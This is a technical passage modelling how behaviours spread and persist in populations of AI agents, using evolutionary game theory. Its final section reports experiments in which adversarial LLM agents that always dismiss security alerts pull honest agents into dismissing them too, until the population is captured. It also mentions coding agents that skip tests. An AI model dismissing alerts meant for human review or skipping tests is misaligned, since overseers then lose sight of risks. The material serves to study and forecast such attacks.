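In games where each type does better when rare, coexistence can end much sooner on a scale-free network than in a well-mixed population, but only under some copying rules. In a well-mixed population, the logarithm of the fixation time grows in proportion to N. Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, reported that on scale-free networks it grows only as N raised to a power below 1. Assaf and Meerson repeat this result in their review, but Sabsovich, Mobilia and Assaf (2017) corrected it in *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs* after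 simulating much larger networks.

Under the voter rule, a randomly chosen agent looks at one of its neighbours and may copy it. Every agent gets the same number of chances to change, but agents copy a hub far more often than they copy others. A chance change in a hub therefore spreads widely, which makes the whole population fluctuate more. Under the link rule, a randomly chosen pair of neighbours meets and either may copy the other, so a hub copies others as often as they copy it. Sabsovich and colleagues found that hubs lower the barrier under the voter rule and leave it unchanged under the link rule. The 2012 paper had used the link rule on networks of at most 4,000 agents, where the effects of the networks' small size looked like a real departure from exponential growth.

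Under the voter rule, the network behaves like a well-mixed population of size

N_eff = N × μ₁²/μ₂,

where μ₁ is the average number of links per agent and μ₂ is the average of the squared number. For ν between 2 and 3, N_eff grows as N to the power 2(ν − 2)/(ν − 1). In simulations of 20,000 to 160,000 agents, the measured powers were 0.35, 0.68 and 0.87 for ν = 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8. The predictions were 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89.

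An AI agent that reads a colleague's transcript and may adopt its method roughly follows the voter rule, because reading the transcript doesn't change the colleague. Suppose 380 of 400 agents have 4 links each and the other 20 have 50. Then μ₁ is 6.3, μ₂ is 140 and N_eff is about 113. In the earlier coexistence example, a well-mixed population of 400 took 2 × 10¹¹ generations to leave the mixture. With these hubs, it would take several thousand. This estimate is rough because the theory assumes that selection is weak and that payoffs depend on the whole population, with links affecting only who copies whom.

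Hubs can also create a barrier to extinction where there was none. For a habit that spreads along links like an infection and that agents drop spontaneously, Assaf and Meerson give the reproduction number as the rate of spread per link divided by the rate of dropping, multiplied by μ₂/μ₁. If the first rate is 0.1 times the second, the habit has a reproduction number of 2.2 in the network with hubs and dies out only through a rare fluctuation. If all 400 agents instead had the same number of links, with the average still 6.3, the reproduction number would be 0.63 and the habit would soon disappear. This calculation replaces the actual links with their averages, and the resulting error is generally unknown.

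### An orchestrator or record that everyone reads

In an extreme case of a hub, 99 workers copy one orchestrating agent, which itself copies a randomly chosen worker. Under the voter rule with no selection, the share of mutants, with each agent weighted by its number of links, stays constant on average. This share must end at 0 or 1, so its starting value is the mutants' chance of taking over. Every link has the orchestrator at one end, so the orchestrator has half the total weight. A behaviour that starts there therefore has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, while one that starts in a worker has a chance of about 0.5 per cent. Adding workers lowers the chance for a behaviour that starts in a worker but doesn't change the orchestrator's 50 per cent.

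A mixture doesn't last in such a group either. Once the orchestrator adopts A, the number of workers with B falls by a roughly constant fraction each generation, and so does the chance that the orchestrator copies one of them and switches back. Even when each type does better in the minority, fixation time grows only with the logarithm of the number of workers. Because fixation faces no barrier proportional to N, the quantities to measure are how often the orchestrator changes its behaviour and what causes the change.

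Whether a shared record acts as a hub depends on what it contains. A record that holds one recommended method, which any agent may overwrite, acts like the orchestrator. An instruction that nobody can overwrite acts like a committed agent that everybody reads. But a record that lists every agent's latest choice gives all readers the same full count, which restores the well-mixed case with its original N. Two systems with identical agents can therefore have very different escape times if one displays every agent's latest choice and the other only the latest recommendation.

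### Why local contact can speed up a switch

Hubs lower the barrier by increasing the effect of chance. In coordination games, local contact can also lower it by letting a new convention take over one neighbourhood at a time. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) finds that when everyone in a large population meets everyone else, the convention they follow depends largely on history, but when agents meet only a few neighbours, rare mistakes can bring about a switch within a reasonable time.

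*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) describes the mechanism on a ring where each agent has two neighbours. An agent usually chooses the best reply to its neighbours and occasionally errs. Suppose the tipping point for A is 40 per cent, so A is the best reply when one neighbour plays A and the other plays B. Two adjacent agents playing A then each give the other a reason to stay with A, and each B agent next to them switches to A when its turn comes. The group playing A grows at both ends until it fills the ring.

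Suppose each agent errs once in 10,000 updates. Among 100 agents on a ring, an error produces a lone A about every 100 generations. Two times in three, a neighbour updates before the lone A does, and a stable pair forms. The average wait for a stable pair is about 150 generations, and the pair then takes about 50 more to spread around the ring. If every agent interacted with every other, about 40 would have to err at almost the same time for A to take over. On a ring of a million agents, many pockets of A form and grow at once, and nine-tenths of the agents have switched after about 190 generations. The reverse change, from A to B, still requires about half of all agents to err together.

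Ellison (2000) states the general principle in *Basins of Attraction* that change is faster when it can happen in small steps between intermediate steady states. Each enlarged pocket on the ring is such a state.

The waiting time for a favoured convention to take over depends on how far links reach as well as on how many neighbours each agent has. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, calculated how the exponent of this waiting time depends on the network when mistakes are very rare. On a ring where each agent has k neighbours on either side, the exponent is at most 4k² in their units, however many agents there are. It also stays bounded on grids and other networks with only short links. On random networks where every agent has the same small number of neighbours, it grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, unless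 the favoured convention has a large advantage. Random links connect any small group using the favoured convention mostly to agents outside the group, so the convention cannot sustain itself there.

Frequent mistakes can remove the barrier to switching even without local contact. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) shows that a well-mixed population switches quickly once the error rate is high enough, because the less favoured convention is then no longer stable. With an initial error rate of about 5 per cent, the switch takes on the order of 20 to 50 revisions per agent. Ellison and colleagues found the same when agents respond to two neighbours and two random members of the population. In their example, the switch is fast when the error rate is above 6.5 per cent. A forecaster should therefore check whether the old convention is stable at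 the measured error rate before calculating how long a population takes to leave it.

Local contact can help a new behaviour take over even when it has an advantage at every share of the population. Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, studied agents that never use a turn on a neighbour of their own type. An AI counterpart would be an agent that tries to convert only colleagues who work differently. In a well-mixed population, residents then aim nearly every turn at the lone mutant. In a population of N agents, a mutant with fitness r relative to the residents takes over with probability 1/(1 + 1/r)^(N−1), which is about 10⁻²² for r = 1.5 and N = 100. On a ring, where only the residents next to the mutant can reach it, the probability is about 20 per cent.

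Here too, the chance of fixation can differ between networks with the same number of links. With 100 agents, four links each and r = 1.5, it was below 0.2 per cent on a square grid and above 7 per cent on a chain of tightly linked clusters.

### Belief contagion among language models

Pockets help a behaviour that needs support from several neighbours. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how much support a language model needs before it accepts a claim. They told Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, that k of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and that the others had not given an opinion. The model had to answer "ADOPT" or "DECLINE", and they read the probability of each answer directly from its output.

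Agents earned nothing by agreeing with their peers. The probability that an agent adopted a claim rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers supported it. Agents had even odds of adopting a plausible temperature when 3 expert peers supported it, but this took about 9.4 peers when they were described as unreliable. Agents with a credulous persona accepted a claim from a single peer, while those with a sceptical persona never did.

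The researchers then placed 30 agents on networks with the same average number of links. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another, and in the random ones they seldom were. For a claim of borderline plausibility, belief reached 67 per cent of agents on average in the clustered networks and 43 per cent in the random ones. Belief also spread further in the clustered networks with Mistral-7B (83 against 65 per cent) and with claims about commuting times (62 against 48 per cent). In Vaid's 256-agent networks, by contrast, cheating spread less in the clustered ones, as one would expect of a behaviour that needs only one exposure.

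These experiments measure spread rather than escape times. In the comparison of networks, agents could gain the belief but not lose it, so T⁻ was zero throughout. The standard persona also included a statement that the agent tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. That statement may have produced part of the S-shape, although De Marzo and colleagues found a similar curve without it.

To test whether agreement lasts, Banerjee and Moghaddas also asked agents that already held the belief whether to maintain or abandon it. They gradually added committed agents, then removed them. Once nearly everyone believed the claim, the group stayed in full agreement even after all the committed agents were removed. The results from adding and removing committed agents differed most for the least plausible claims. De Marzo and colleagues observed the same hysteresis, but it has an additional cause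 here, because these agents have access to their current belief and answer a different question once they hold it.

For such agents, an escape-time estimate needs both measured curves:

T⁺ = (1 − x) × P(adopt) and T⁻ = x × [1 − P(maintain)].

Using the adoption curve for both rates would make the consensus look much easier to leave than it is. How long the consensus would last depends on the small probability that an agent abandons a belief everyone else holds, and a short simulation of 30 agents cannot estimate that probability precisely.

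### Two roles, two counts

Suppose 50 planners hand tasks to 50 workers, and both sides can use format A or format B. Planners learn from other planners and workers from other workers, but each agent's payoff depends on how many agents in the other role use its format. Each role therefore needs its own payoff table, and game theorists call the pair a bimatrix game. We also have to count the agents using A separately in each role, since 30 agents using A could be 30 planners, 30 workers or any combination.

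This changes which outcomes are stable. In a single population, when each behaviour does better while rare, agents settle into a mixture. With two roles, suppose planners do better with A when few workers use it, and workers do better with A when few planners use it. If the share of planners using A rises slightly above the balance point, workers move towards B, which makes A even more attractive to planners. Eventually all planners use one behaviour and all workers use the other. There is no escape time from a mixture to estimate here, because planners don't compete with each other.

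If the roles have opposed interests, behaviour can instead cycle. For example, workers may gain by cutting corners when few planners check their work, while planners gain by checking when many workers cut corners. Under the Fermi rule, the cycles stay the same size in an infinite population. In a finite one, there is again no barrier, and chance widens the cycles until all agents in one role behave the same way, which takes a number of generations roughly proportional to N.

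When both roles gain by matching, there is a barrier, and in one special case it can be calculated by hand. Let x be the share of planners using A and y the share of workers. Planners start to favour A when y passes y*, and workers when x passes x*. Suppose there are N agents in each role and both have the same stake in matching, g = a − c + d − b. Under the Fermi rule,

S(x, y) = wg(xy* + yx* − xy),

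and the barrier from all-B to all-A is wg × x* × y*. With the payoffs of the earlier file-format example, N times the barrier is 6.25 for 50 planners and 50 workers, exactly as for 100 agents in a single role.

Unequal roles can lower the barrier to a takeover by reducing the product x* × y*. If planners favour A once 20 per cent of workers use it, while workers need 80 per cent of planners to use it, the barrier multiplied by N falls from 6.25 to 4. The exponential factor in the chance of a takeover is then about ten times larger, although the average tipping point is still one half. A takeover also needs at least one mutant in each role, because a lone planner with the new format has no worker to pass it to other workers.

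### Finding the most likely path

The special case works because adding up ln(T⁻/T⁺) between two mixtures gives the same total by every route. If planners have more at stake than workers, the total depends on the route. The exact sums for one role also no longer apply, because they require the population to pass through every value of n in turn, and a population with two counts can bypass any given mixture.

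For small groups, a computer can still find the exact answer. With 50 agents in each role there are 2,601 states, and the chance of a takeover from each state is an average of the chances from its neighbouring states. This gives linear equations that standard software solves quickly. With 1,000 agents in each role there are about a million states, and the probabilities may be too small for ordinary arithmetic, so WKB becomes useful again.

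Let U⁺ and U⁻ be the rates at which the number of planners using A rises and falls, and V⁺ and V⁻ the corresponding rates for workers. The WKB equation for two roles of equal size is

U⁺(eᵖ − 1) + U⁻(e⁻ᵖ − 1) + V⁺(e^q − 1) + V⁻(e^(−q) − 1) = 0,

where p and q are the slopes of S in the x and y directions. With one count, the equation had one unknown slope and could be solved separately at each x. With two, it leaves a range of possible slopes at every point, and only following whole paths shows which combination leads from the starting state to the target. The barrier is the total of p dx + q dy along the most likely path.

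Assaf and Meerson describe two ways to find that path numerically. The shooting method calculates paths that start very close to the stable state, changing the starting direction until one reaches the target. It works well with two counts but becomes awkward with three. The iteration method starts with guessed slopes, calculates the path forwards in time, uses that path to recalculate the slopes backwards from the end, and repeats until the path and slopes stop changing.

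A population may leave a state by a different path from the one it took to get there. In a disease model with separate counts of susceptible and infected people, the disease's most likely path to extinction is a spiral very different from the one by which it became established. Someone monitoring planners and workers therefore cannot assume that a switch back would retrace the original switch. A population may also have several escape routes. In a model of rabbits and foxes, the foxes can die out alone, or the rabbits can disappear first and the foxes starve. At one parameter setting, the barriers for these two routes were 0.0067 and 0.0167 per unit of N, so for N = 1,000 the second route is about 20,000 times less likely, ignoring the factors in front of the exponentials.

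WKB generally does not determine those factors when there are several counts. A researcher could set the factor for larger groups by solving the exact equations for a few small groups and comparing the results with the calculated exponent.

### When there is no payoff to put in the table

A bimatrix calculation still assumes that copying depends on payoffs. The agents studied by De Marzo and colleagues and by Banerjee and Moghaddas changed their answers without earning anything. One can still define the "fitness advantage" of A as ln(T⁺/T⁻), which equals w times the payoff difference under the Fermi rule. For these agents, however, it is only another way to express the measured rates. In the earlier example with β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, it is −0.20 when 30 per cent of agents hold A. It changes sign three times as x goes from 0 to 1, which no choice of a, b, c and d can reproduce.

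A fitness obtained in this way can't predict what happens when someone changes the agents' rewards. Doubling a bonus doubles a payoff difference in the model, but agents that respond to what their colleagues say may ignore the larger bonus. Researchers would have to measure the rates again under the new rewards.

With two roles, the researcher has to measure how a planner responds to every combination of planners' and workers' choices, and do the same for workers. Eleven shares in each role make 121 combinations. At 200 answers per combination, each role needs 24,200 answers, compared with 2,200 for a single population. If tests show that planners respond only to workers' choices, 2,200 answers per role are enough.

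## Changing population size and copies that change together

The calculations for one role and for two assume that the number of agents is fixed and that only one agent changes at a time. Both assumptions can easily fail for software, because an operator can start 300 more instances in a minute and a new release can change all of them at once.

### A growing population

Escape times grow as exp(N × barrier), so rare switches become less frequent as agents are added. Adding agents also makes it harder for a group to leave a wrong behaviour it has settled on. In the opinion example with β = 1.5, a group of 50 agents leaves the disfavoured opinion after about 400 generations. If the operator first enlarges the group to 200 and the newcomers adopt the prevailing opinion, leaving takes about 2.4 million generations.

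Ke and Meng (2026), in *Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model*, analyse a growing group whose members never leave or change type. The founders are all of one type. Candidates of two types apply, and randomly chosen members judge each one, approving their own type except when they make an error. The group admits a candidate only if all the judges approve.

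With one judge per candidate, any error rate above zero eventually dilutes the founders' type to half of the group, if both types apply equally often. The dilution is slow, because each newcomer changes the composition of a large group very little. With ten founders and a 10 per cent error rate, the founders' type makes up about 70 per cent of the group at 1,000 members and 55 per cent at a million. With two judges and the same error rate, their share settles at about 98 per cent.

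If the other type applies more often, a group dominated by the founders' type can be metastable. Ke and Meng estimate its escape time by holding N fixed, which gives a time that grows exponentially with N, as usual. In the real process N keeps rising and random variation in the group's composition shrinks as 1/√N, so escapes become rarer. Ke and Meng leave open how long an escape takes when N changes. They also calculate the barrier from a diffusion approximation, so its exponent may be inaccurate far from the point where the metastable state disappears.

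For agents that copy one another, we can roughly estimate the effect of changing population size by adding up the chance of escape in each generation, 1/τ, at the size the population has then. In the earlier coexistence example, a mixture in a fixed population of 50 lasts 246 generations on average and is certain to end. If the population instead gains one agent every ten generations, without limit, and newcomers match the current mixture, the chances add up to only about 0.8, which gives the mixture a 45 per cent chance of never ending. Even very slow growth can keep the total finite and so leave the mixture some chance of never ending. With a barrier of 0.0625, it is enough for the population to gain more than about 11 agents each time its age doubles.

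New instances may not match the current mixture, though. If they all start with the default behaviour, growth dilutes the mutants, and they can't take over completely while new instances keep arriving.

### Instances started and stopped on demand

Operators also shrink populations, and the smallest size then matters most. Suppose the coexisting population has 400 agents for three weeks out of four and 50 in the fourth, with one generation per hour. Almost all the risk of losing one behaviour falls in the weeks with 50 agents. Since those are only a quarter of the time, the mean time to lose a behaviour is roughly four times the 246 generations it would take at a constant 50 agents, or about six weeks. A constant population of the average size, about 310, would keep both behaviours for around a billion generations.

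This estimate works because a quiet week is much longer than the roughly 16 generations the mixture takes to adjust to a new size. Assaf and Meerson describe the same contrast between slow and fast changes for a population whose birth rate rises and falls regularly. When the changes are slow, the lowest birth rate in the cycle determines the barrier to extinction, so a swing of 50 per cent either way halves the exponent. Fast changes nearly average out, and the same swing at an angular frequency five times the birth rate lowers the exponent by only about 0.25 per cent.

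How the operator chooses which instances to stop also matters. Stopping them at random roughly preserves the mix of behaviours, but restarting the whole service from one saved instance makes that instance's behaviour universal. If the operator picks the saved instance at random, a behaviour's chance of taking over equals its current share of the population.

The agents' behaviour may determine how many agents there are. In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015) model individuals that reproduce at a constant rate and compete in pairs, with payoffs determining who survives. A population whose members earn more from one another therefore grows larger. In a population of fixed size, by contrast, a behaviour can take over and leave everyone worse off without reducing N.

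In Huang and colleagues' snowdrift example, A cooperates, B defects, and the payoffs are a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 1.5 and d = 0.05. The fixed-size formula for x* gives a mixture with 47 per cent cooperators. Their model gives one with about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, or 98 per cent cooperators. Defectors still do better when rare, but chance can remove 18 individuals far more easily than several hundred. A forecaster who used the fixed-size formula would therefore predict much longer coexistence than the model gives.

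In *Evolutionary Dynamics with Fluctuating Population Sizes and Strong Mutualism*, Chotibut and Nelson (2014) likewise found that theory that assumes a fixed population size did not describe their simulations when the two types strongly benefited each other.

In Huang and colleagues' model, the only permanent outcome is that both types go extinct. One type usually disappears first, and the other then fluctuates around its own typical number until it dies out as well. For AI agents, the equivalent of total extinction is an operator closing the service. If a behaviour makes a group perform badly, the operator could close the service before copying either brings the behaviour to fixation or eliminates it.

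The direction of the feedback depends on the operator's scaling rule. If the operator adds instances when customers are satisfied, coding agents that skip tests may shrink their own population. If the operator adds instances when the task queue grows, the bugs these agents leave behind could create more work and so more agents. In either case, T⁺ and T⁻ depend on both N and the mutants' share, so the calculation has to track two counts, as it did for planners and workers.

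### A release that replaces every copy

A release can change every copy without a barrier to cross. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer replaces all copies once a month, and each release independently has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a certain behaviour. The mean wait is 1/0.01, or 100 months, whether there are ten copies or ten million. The behaviour has an 11 per cent chance of arriving within a year and an even chance of arriving within 69 months.

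The table compares this wait with those in the earlier file-format example, at one generation per hour.

| N | Mean wait for a takeover by copying | Mean wait for a release | Mean wait for whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 years | 8.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 100 | 190 years | 8.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 200 | 70,000 years | 8.3 years | 8.3 years |

For 200 agents, the barrier has almost no effect on the forecast. An analyst who calculated only the escape time would be wrong by a factor of more than 8,000, even if they had measured the adoption curve perfectly.

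Releases also limit how long a behaviour lasts. If a behaviour that has taken over by copying depends on something the release replaces, such as the weights or the standard prompt, it lasts two weeks on average before the next release, which has a 99 per cent chance of removing it. If it depends on memory files that the developer leaves alone, it may survive many releases.

The chance per release is hard to estimate because there are few releases. If none of the last 30 carried the behaviour, the true chance could still be nearly 10 per cent, which would make the mean wait about 11 months. The chance may also rise as the behaviour spreads, for example if the developer trains new versions on the agents' transcripts.

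### Several agents changing in one step

Between single changes and complete replacement lie bursts, such as a shared log that converts five agents in one update. Assaf and Meerson consider a population in which each birth event adds k newcomers. The events are rarer to compensate, so the average growth is the same as with single births. Near the point where the population can barely sustain itself, bursts divide the exponent of the extinction time by

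½ × [1 + (average of k²)/(average of k)].

If k is always 5, this is 3. An exponent of 15 then becomes 5, and the population dies out about 13,000 times sooner, although the equation for its average size has not changed.

Assaf and Meerson add that bursts can make rare events either more or less likely, depending on the process, so an analyst can't assume that ignoring bursts gives an upper limit on the escape time.

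Population geneticists study bursts as very uneven numbers of offspring. *Exchangeable coalescents beyond the Cannings class* describes a model in which one randomly chosen individual produces enough copies in a single generation to replace a random fraction of the population. Similarly, one AI agent's prompt template might become popular and replace those of a third of the other agents overnight. A neutral mutant still has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, but it can do so much faster than it would without bursts.

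With selection, uneven copying can also change the chance of takeover. A classical rule estimates the chance that a slightly better mutant takes over as twice its advantage divided by the variance in offspring number. The variance in the Moran process is about 2, so a 10 per cent advantage gives a chance of about 10 per cent, close to the 9 per cent from the exact formula. If the variance were 20, the rule would give 1 per cent. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020) finds that when offspring numbers are so skewed that their variance grows without limit as the population grows, the chance is also far lower than in the ordinary case.

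Other forms of uneven copying have the opposite effect. *Generalized population models and the nature of genetic drift* (Der, Epstein and Plotkin, 2011) compares a large family of models with the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model in population genetics, which draws each new generation at random from the previous one. In all the models, the change in a type's share per generation had the same mean and variance. Yet the time a neutral type took to fix or disappear, and the chance that a favoured type would fix, differed by orders of magnitude between models. In some models, a new mutant was certain to take over.

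Alter and Louzoun show in *Population Growth Combined with Wide Offspring Distributions can Increase Fixation Rate* that, for many realistic distributions of offspring number, rare, very large reproduction events contribute more in larger populations. In such models, larger populations can have less genetic diversity. If a popular template tends to reach the same fraction of agents regardless of population size, a thousand agents may be no better protected from its takeover than a hundred.

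### Conditions that change for everyone

A shared condition can also alter every agent's transition rates while the agents still change one at a time. For example, a week of urgent tasks may make every coding agent more willing to skip tests. Biologists call such variation environmental noise.

Environmental noise can remove most of the protection that a large population provides against extinction. Assaf and Meerson report that, for a population without a tipping point, the extinction time grows exponentially with population size N when there is no environmental noise. With strong noise that varies quickly, it grows only as a power of N, and with strong noise that varies slowly, it hardly depends on N. If the population has a tipping point below which it collapses, strong noise removes nearly all the dependence on N. Noise of a given strength causes extinction sooner if bad conditions last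 longer.

These results come from models close to the point where the established state disappears, but the reason for them applies more widely. In constant conditions, the population leaves the established state only if many independent chance events go the same way, which becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. When conditions turn bad enough, selection itself moves the population out of that state, and the probability of such conditions does not depend on N.

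In the opinion example, with β = 1.5 and a bias of 0.05 towards opinion A, a group of 100 agents leaves its favoured state about once every 3 billion generations. That state exists only while the bias is above −0.14. Suppose the bias changes daily with the wording of a shared news feed, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06. It then falls below −0.14 on about one day in 1,200. If one such day is long enough for the group to cross over, the mean wait is a little over three years, whether the group has 100 agents or 100,000. If the group needs several such days in a row, the wait depends on how long the news feed keeps the same slant.

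A single interruption can have a similar effect. Assaf and Meerson consider a population just above the threshold for survival whose births stop for a time T, measured in average lifetimes. The chance that it dies out because of this is about exp(−S), where S is the usual exponent multiplied by 2/(1 + e^T). A halt of one lifetime therefore reduces an exponent of 20 to about 11. Taking a shared log offline would be such a halt for a habit that agents learn from the log and eventually drop. In this example, the habit would be roughly ten thousand times more likely to disappear during the interruption than in an ordinary period of the same length.

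### How many independent agents are there?

Shared conditions and joint changes both make agents' choices correlated. If every pair of choices has a correlation ρ, the share of N agents that choose A varies as much as it would among

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, N_eff is about 20. If each agent chooses A half the time, the number choosing A typically varies by about 113 either way, compared with 16 for independent agents. Adding agents barely helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. A million agents with the same correlation also fluctuate like 20.

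In Ke and Meng's model, judges are independent given the candidate's type, but their verdicts are correlated because they all see the same candidate. If 64 per cent of a group is of one type, judges make errors 10 per cent of the time and both types apply equally often, the correlation between two verdicts is 0.05, which could easily go unnoticed.

The correlation has to be measured at a fixed share of mutants, because agents that follow the majority will agree with one another when they see the same majority, and the adoption curve already includes that effect. The formula should include only the agreement that remains when the share is held fixed.

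In the earlier coexistence example, 1,000 independent agents would keep their mixture for about 10²⁷ generations. With N_eff = 20, N_eff times the barrier is only about 1.2, so the mixture would not last long. Treating the agents as independent is therefore unsafe here, but putting 20 into the escape formula doesn't give a reliable answer either. N_eff matches the variance of ordinary fluctuations, but escape is a rare event that depends on extreme fluctuations, which can differ enormously between populations with the same variance.

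The table shows the chance that all 1,000 agents choose A in the same round under four assumptions. In every case, each agent chooses A half the time. In the last three, the average correlation is 0.05 and the typical variation is almost identical.

| How the agents' choices are related | Chance that all 1,000 choose A |
|---|---|
| Independent | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| All see the same item, which shifts each agent's chance of choosing A to 61 or 39 per cent | about 10⁻²¹⁴ |
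| Twenty blocks of 50 agents, each of which always agrees | 1 in a million |
| In 5 per cent of rounds, all follow one random signal | 1 in 40 |

Only the twenty blocks behave like 20 independent agents. A shared item that slightly influences every agent makes unanimity far less likely than you would estimate from N_eff, and an occasional signal that they all follow makes it far more likely. Der and colleagues identified the same problem in population genetics, where models with the same effective population size gave very different fixation probabilities.

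N_eff can fail even when it gives nearly the right exponent. In Assaf and Meerson's model, bursts of five triple the variance of the population's size, and dividing N by three gives the correct exponent near the survival threshold. Farther from the threshold, where each member would produce two newcomers in its lifetime without competition, the correct exponent is 0.0539N, but dividing by three gives 0.0511N. At N = 500, this makes the exponential factor about a quarter of its correct value.

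N_eff is therefore most useful as a warning. If it is much smaller than N, the forecaster needs to find out what makes the agents change together and how often that happens.

### Mutants that displace only residents

Besides a constant N and one change at a time, the standard Moran process assumes that each copy replaces a random member. A mutant's copy therefore often replaces another mutant, which leaves n unchanged. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak, 2025) studies mutants, called replacers, whose copies always replace a resident.

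Unlike in the earlier network study, residents here still replace members at random. If replacers reproduce as fast as residents, the ratio of the transition rates is

T⁺/T⁻ = (N − 1)/(N − n).

A lone replacer has no advantage, because there is no other mutant for its copy to replace. The ratio rises as mutants spread and reaches N − 1 when only one resident remains.

For large N, the chance that one replacer takes over is about √[2/(πN)]. With 100 agents, this is 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for an ordinary neutral mutant. With 10,000 agents, it is 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for the neutral mutant.

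The reverse change is much less likely. Once replacers have taken over, a lone agent of the old type has a chance of about 2/e^(N−1) of winning the population back, or 2 × 10⁻⁴³ for 100 agents. The WKB integral explains why this chance is so small. ln(T⁺/T⁻) is approximately −ln(1 − x), which integrates to exactly 1 from x = 0 to x = 1, so the barrier to reversal is 1 per agent, compared with 0.0625 in the file-format example.

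Replacers can prevail even when they reproduce more slowly than residents. If their reproduction rate is r times that of residents, this adds ln r to ln(T⁺/T⁻) at every n, and the area becomes 1 + ln r. The area is positive when r is above 1/e, about 0.37. Pecho and colleagues prove that when r is above this threshold and mutations are rare, replacers make up most of a large population in the very long run.

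In practice, the population may never reach that long run. With r = 0.5 and 100 agents, a single replacer takes over only about twice in 10 billion attempts. If one new replacer appears every 100 generations, the mean wait would be about 500 billion generations. The result matters more for a population where replacers are already common, perhaps because a release introduced them, since copying alone would almost never remove them.

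The exact sums and WKB still work for replacers in a well-mixed population, provided that T⁺ and T⁻ don't come from the standard Moran rule. Rates measured only while mutants are rare would barely differ from that rule, because replacers gain most of their advantage after they become common.

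## Testing a forecast on a running population

An experimenter can't wait a billion generations to check an escape time. But agents' measured responses to one another also predict the population's average behaviour, and that prediction can be tested in a few dozen rounds. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) forecasts how far a few adversaries would shift a group's decisions, using only logs from before the adversaries arrived.

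### Forecasting an average from ordinary logs

Twelve agents running on Llama-3.1-8B act as security analysts. In each round, 12 randomly drawn pairs consider the same alert about a data transfer, and each agent chooses whether to escalate it to a human or dismiss it. An agent sees its partner's choice only after making its own, and it remembers its last five encounters. Under its instructions, it earns points for matching its partner. After 15 rounds, the researchers replace k agents with adversaries that always dismiss the alert and give a fixed reason. The evidence in the main scenario is borderline, so dismissal isn't clearly wrong.

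Let g(d) be the average probability that an honest agent dismisses the alert when d of its five remembered partners did. Magistrali and Shani estimated g from twelve runs without adversaries. They assumed that adversaries change how often agents see dismissals but not how agents respond to them. If honest agents dismiss with probability m, a random partner dismisses with probability

φ = [(N − k)m + k]/N.

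Treating the five memories as independent draws, the forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

m = F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d), summed from d = 0 to 5.

Here C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d encounters out of five. For the last five rows of the table, the researchers also excluded the agent from its own pool of partners.

| Agents | Adversaries | Forecast dismissal | Measured dismissal |
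|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.710 | 0.681 |
| 48 | 16 | 0.656 | 0.626 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.707 | 0.674 |

The first three forecasts were the main test, and all were within 0.008 of the measured values. The researchers had fixed these forecasts in advance, although earlier attacks with 1, 3 and 6 adversaries had helped them choose the type of model. Their criterion for success, an error below 0.05, was loose enough that guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed, but the average error would have been 0.029, five times that of the forecasts.

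The forecasts for 24 and 48 agents also met the criterion, but every forecast with adversaries was too high, by 0.025 to 0.033. Across the larger set of tests, a straight line fitted to g had an average error of 0.010, compared with 0.023 for the measured curve.

A forecast can also be accurate because its errors cancel out. With two adversaries, agents dismissed more often at a given d than estimated from the logs, which raised the average by 0.028. The memories also did not follow the assumed distribution, which lowered the average by 0.021.

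The method did worse in a second scenario, where one minor log record was missing and g rose from 0.21 with no remembered dismissals to 0.66 with five. Solving the equation gives an average dismissal rate of about 0.24 without adversaries and 0.48 with six, but the measured average over 30 rounds of attack was about 0.11 higher. Ordinary logs contain the least data on the situations that an attack makes common. Here, only 11 logged decisions came from agents that remembered five dismissals, although with six adversaries about a quarter of memories should contain five dismissals.

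The forecast also uses only the number of dismissals. When honest agents in the main scenario could read one another's reasons, average dismissal was below the forecasts, staying between 0.41 and 0.52 with one to six adversaries.

Testing one agent alone was less reliable than using the logs. Magistrali and Shani gave a single agent invented histories and simulated a population from its answers, which overestimated dismissal by 0.18 when there were no adversaries. Single-agent tests can work if they reproduce what agents will see in the population. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reports this for networks of 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a post. Agents almost never shared a post when they saw 2 of their 10 contacts share it, but when they saw 20 of 100 share it, they did so with probability 0.20 to 0.94, depending on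 the post. Sharing probabilities measured separately for each number of contacts predicted how far posts spread, but probabilities averaged over numbers of contacts often did not. These agents had no memory, so a test prompt could match a live one exactly. Realistic histories are harder to invent for agents whose memories come from interacting with one another.

### A shifted average and a capture

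Magistrali and Shani call a population captured when at least 75 per cent of honest agents' latest choices are dismissals at the end of three rounds in a row. This can happen even if honest agents' average dismissal rate is below 75 per cent. With six adversaries among 12 agents, honest agents dismissed 69 per cent of the time on average, yet all eight runs reached capture within 60 rounds.

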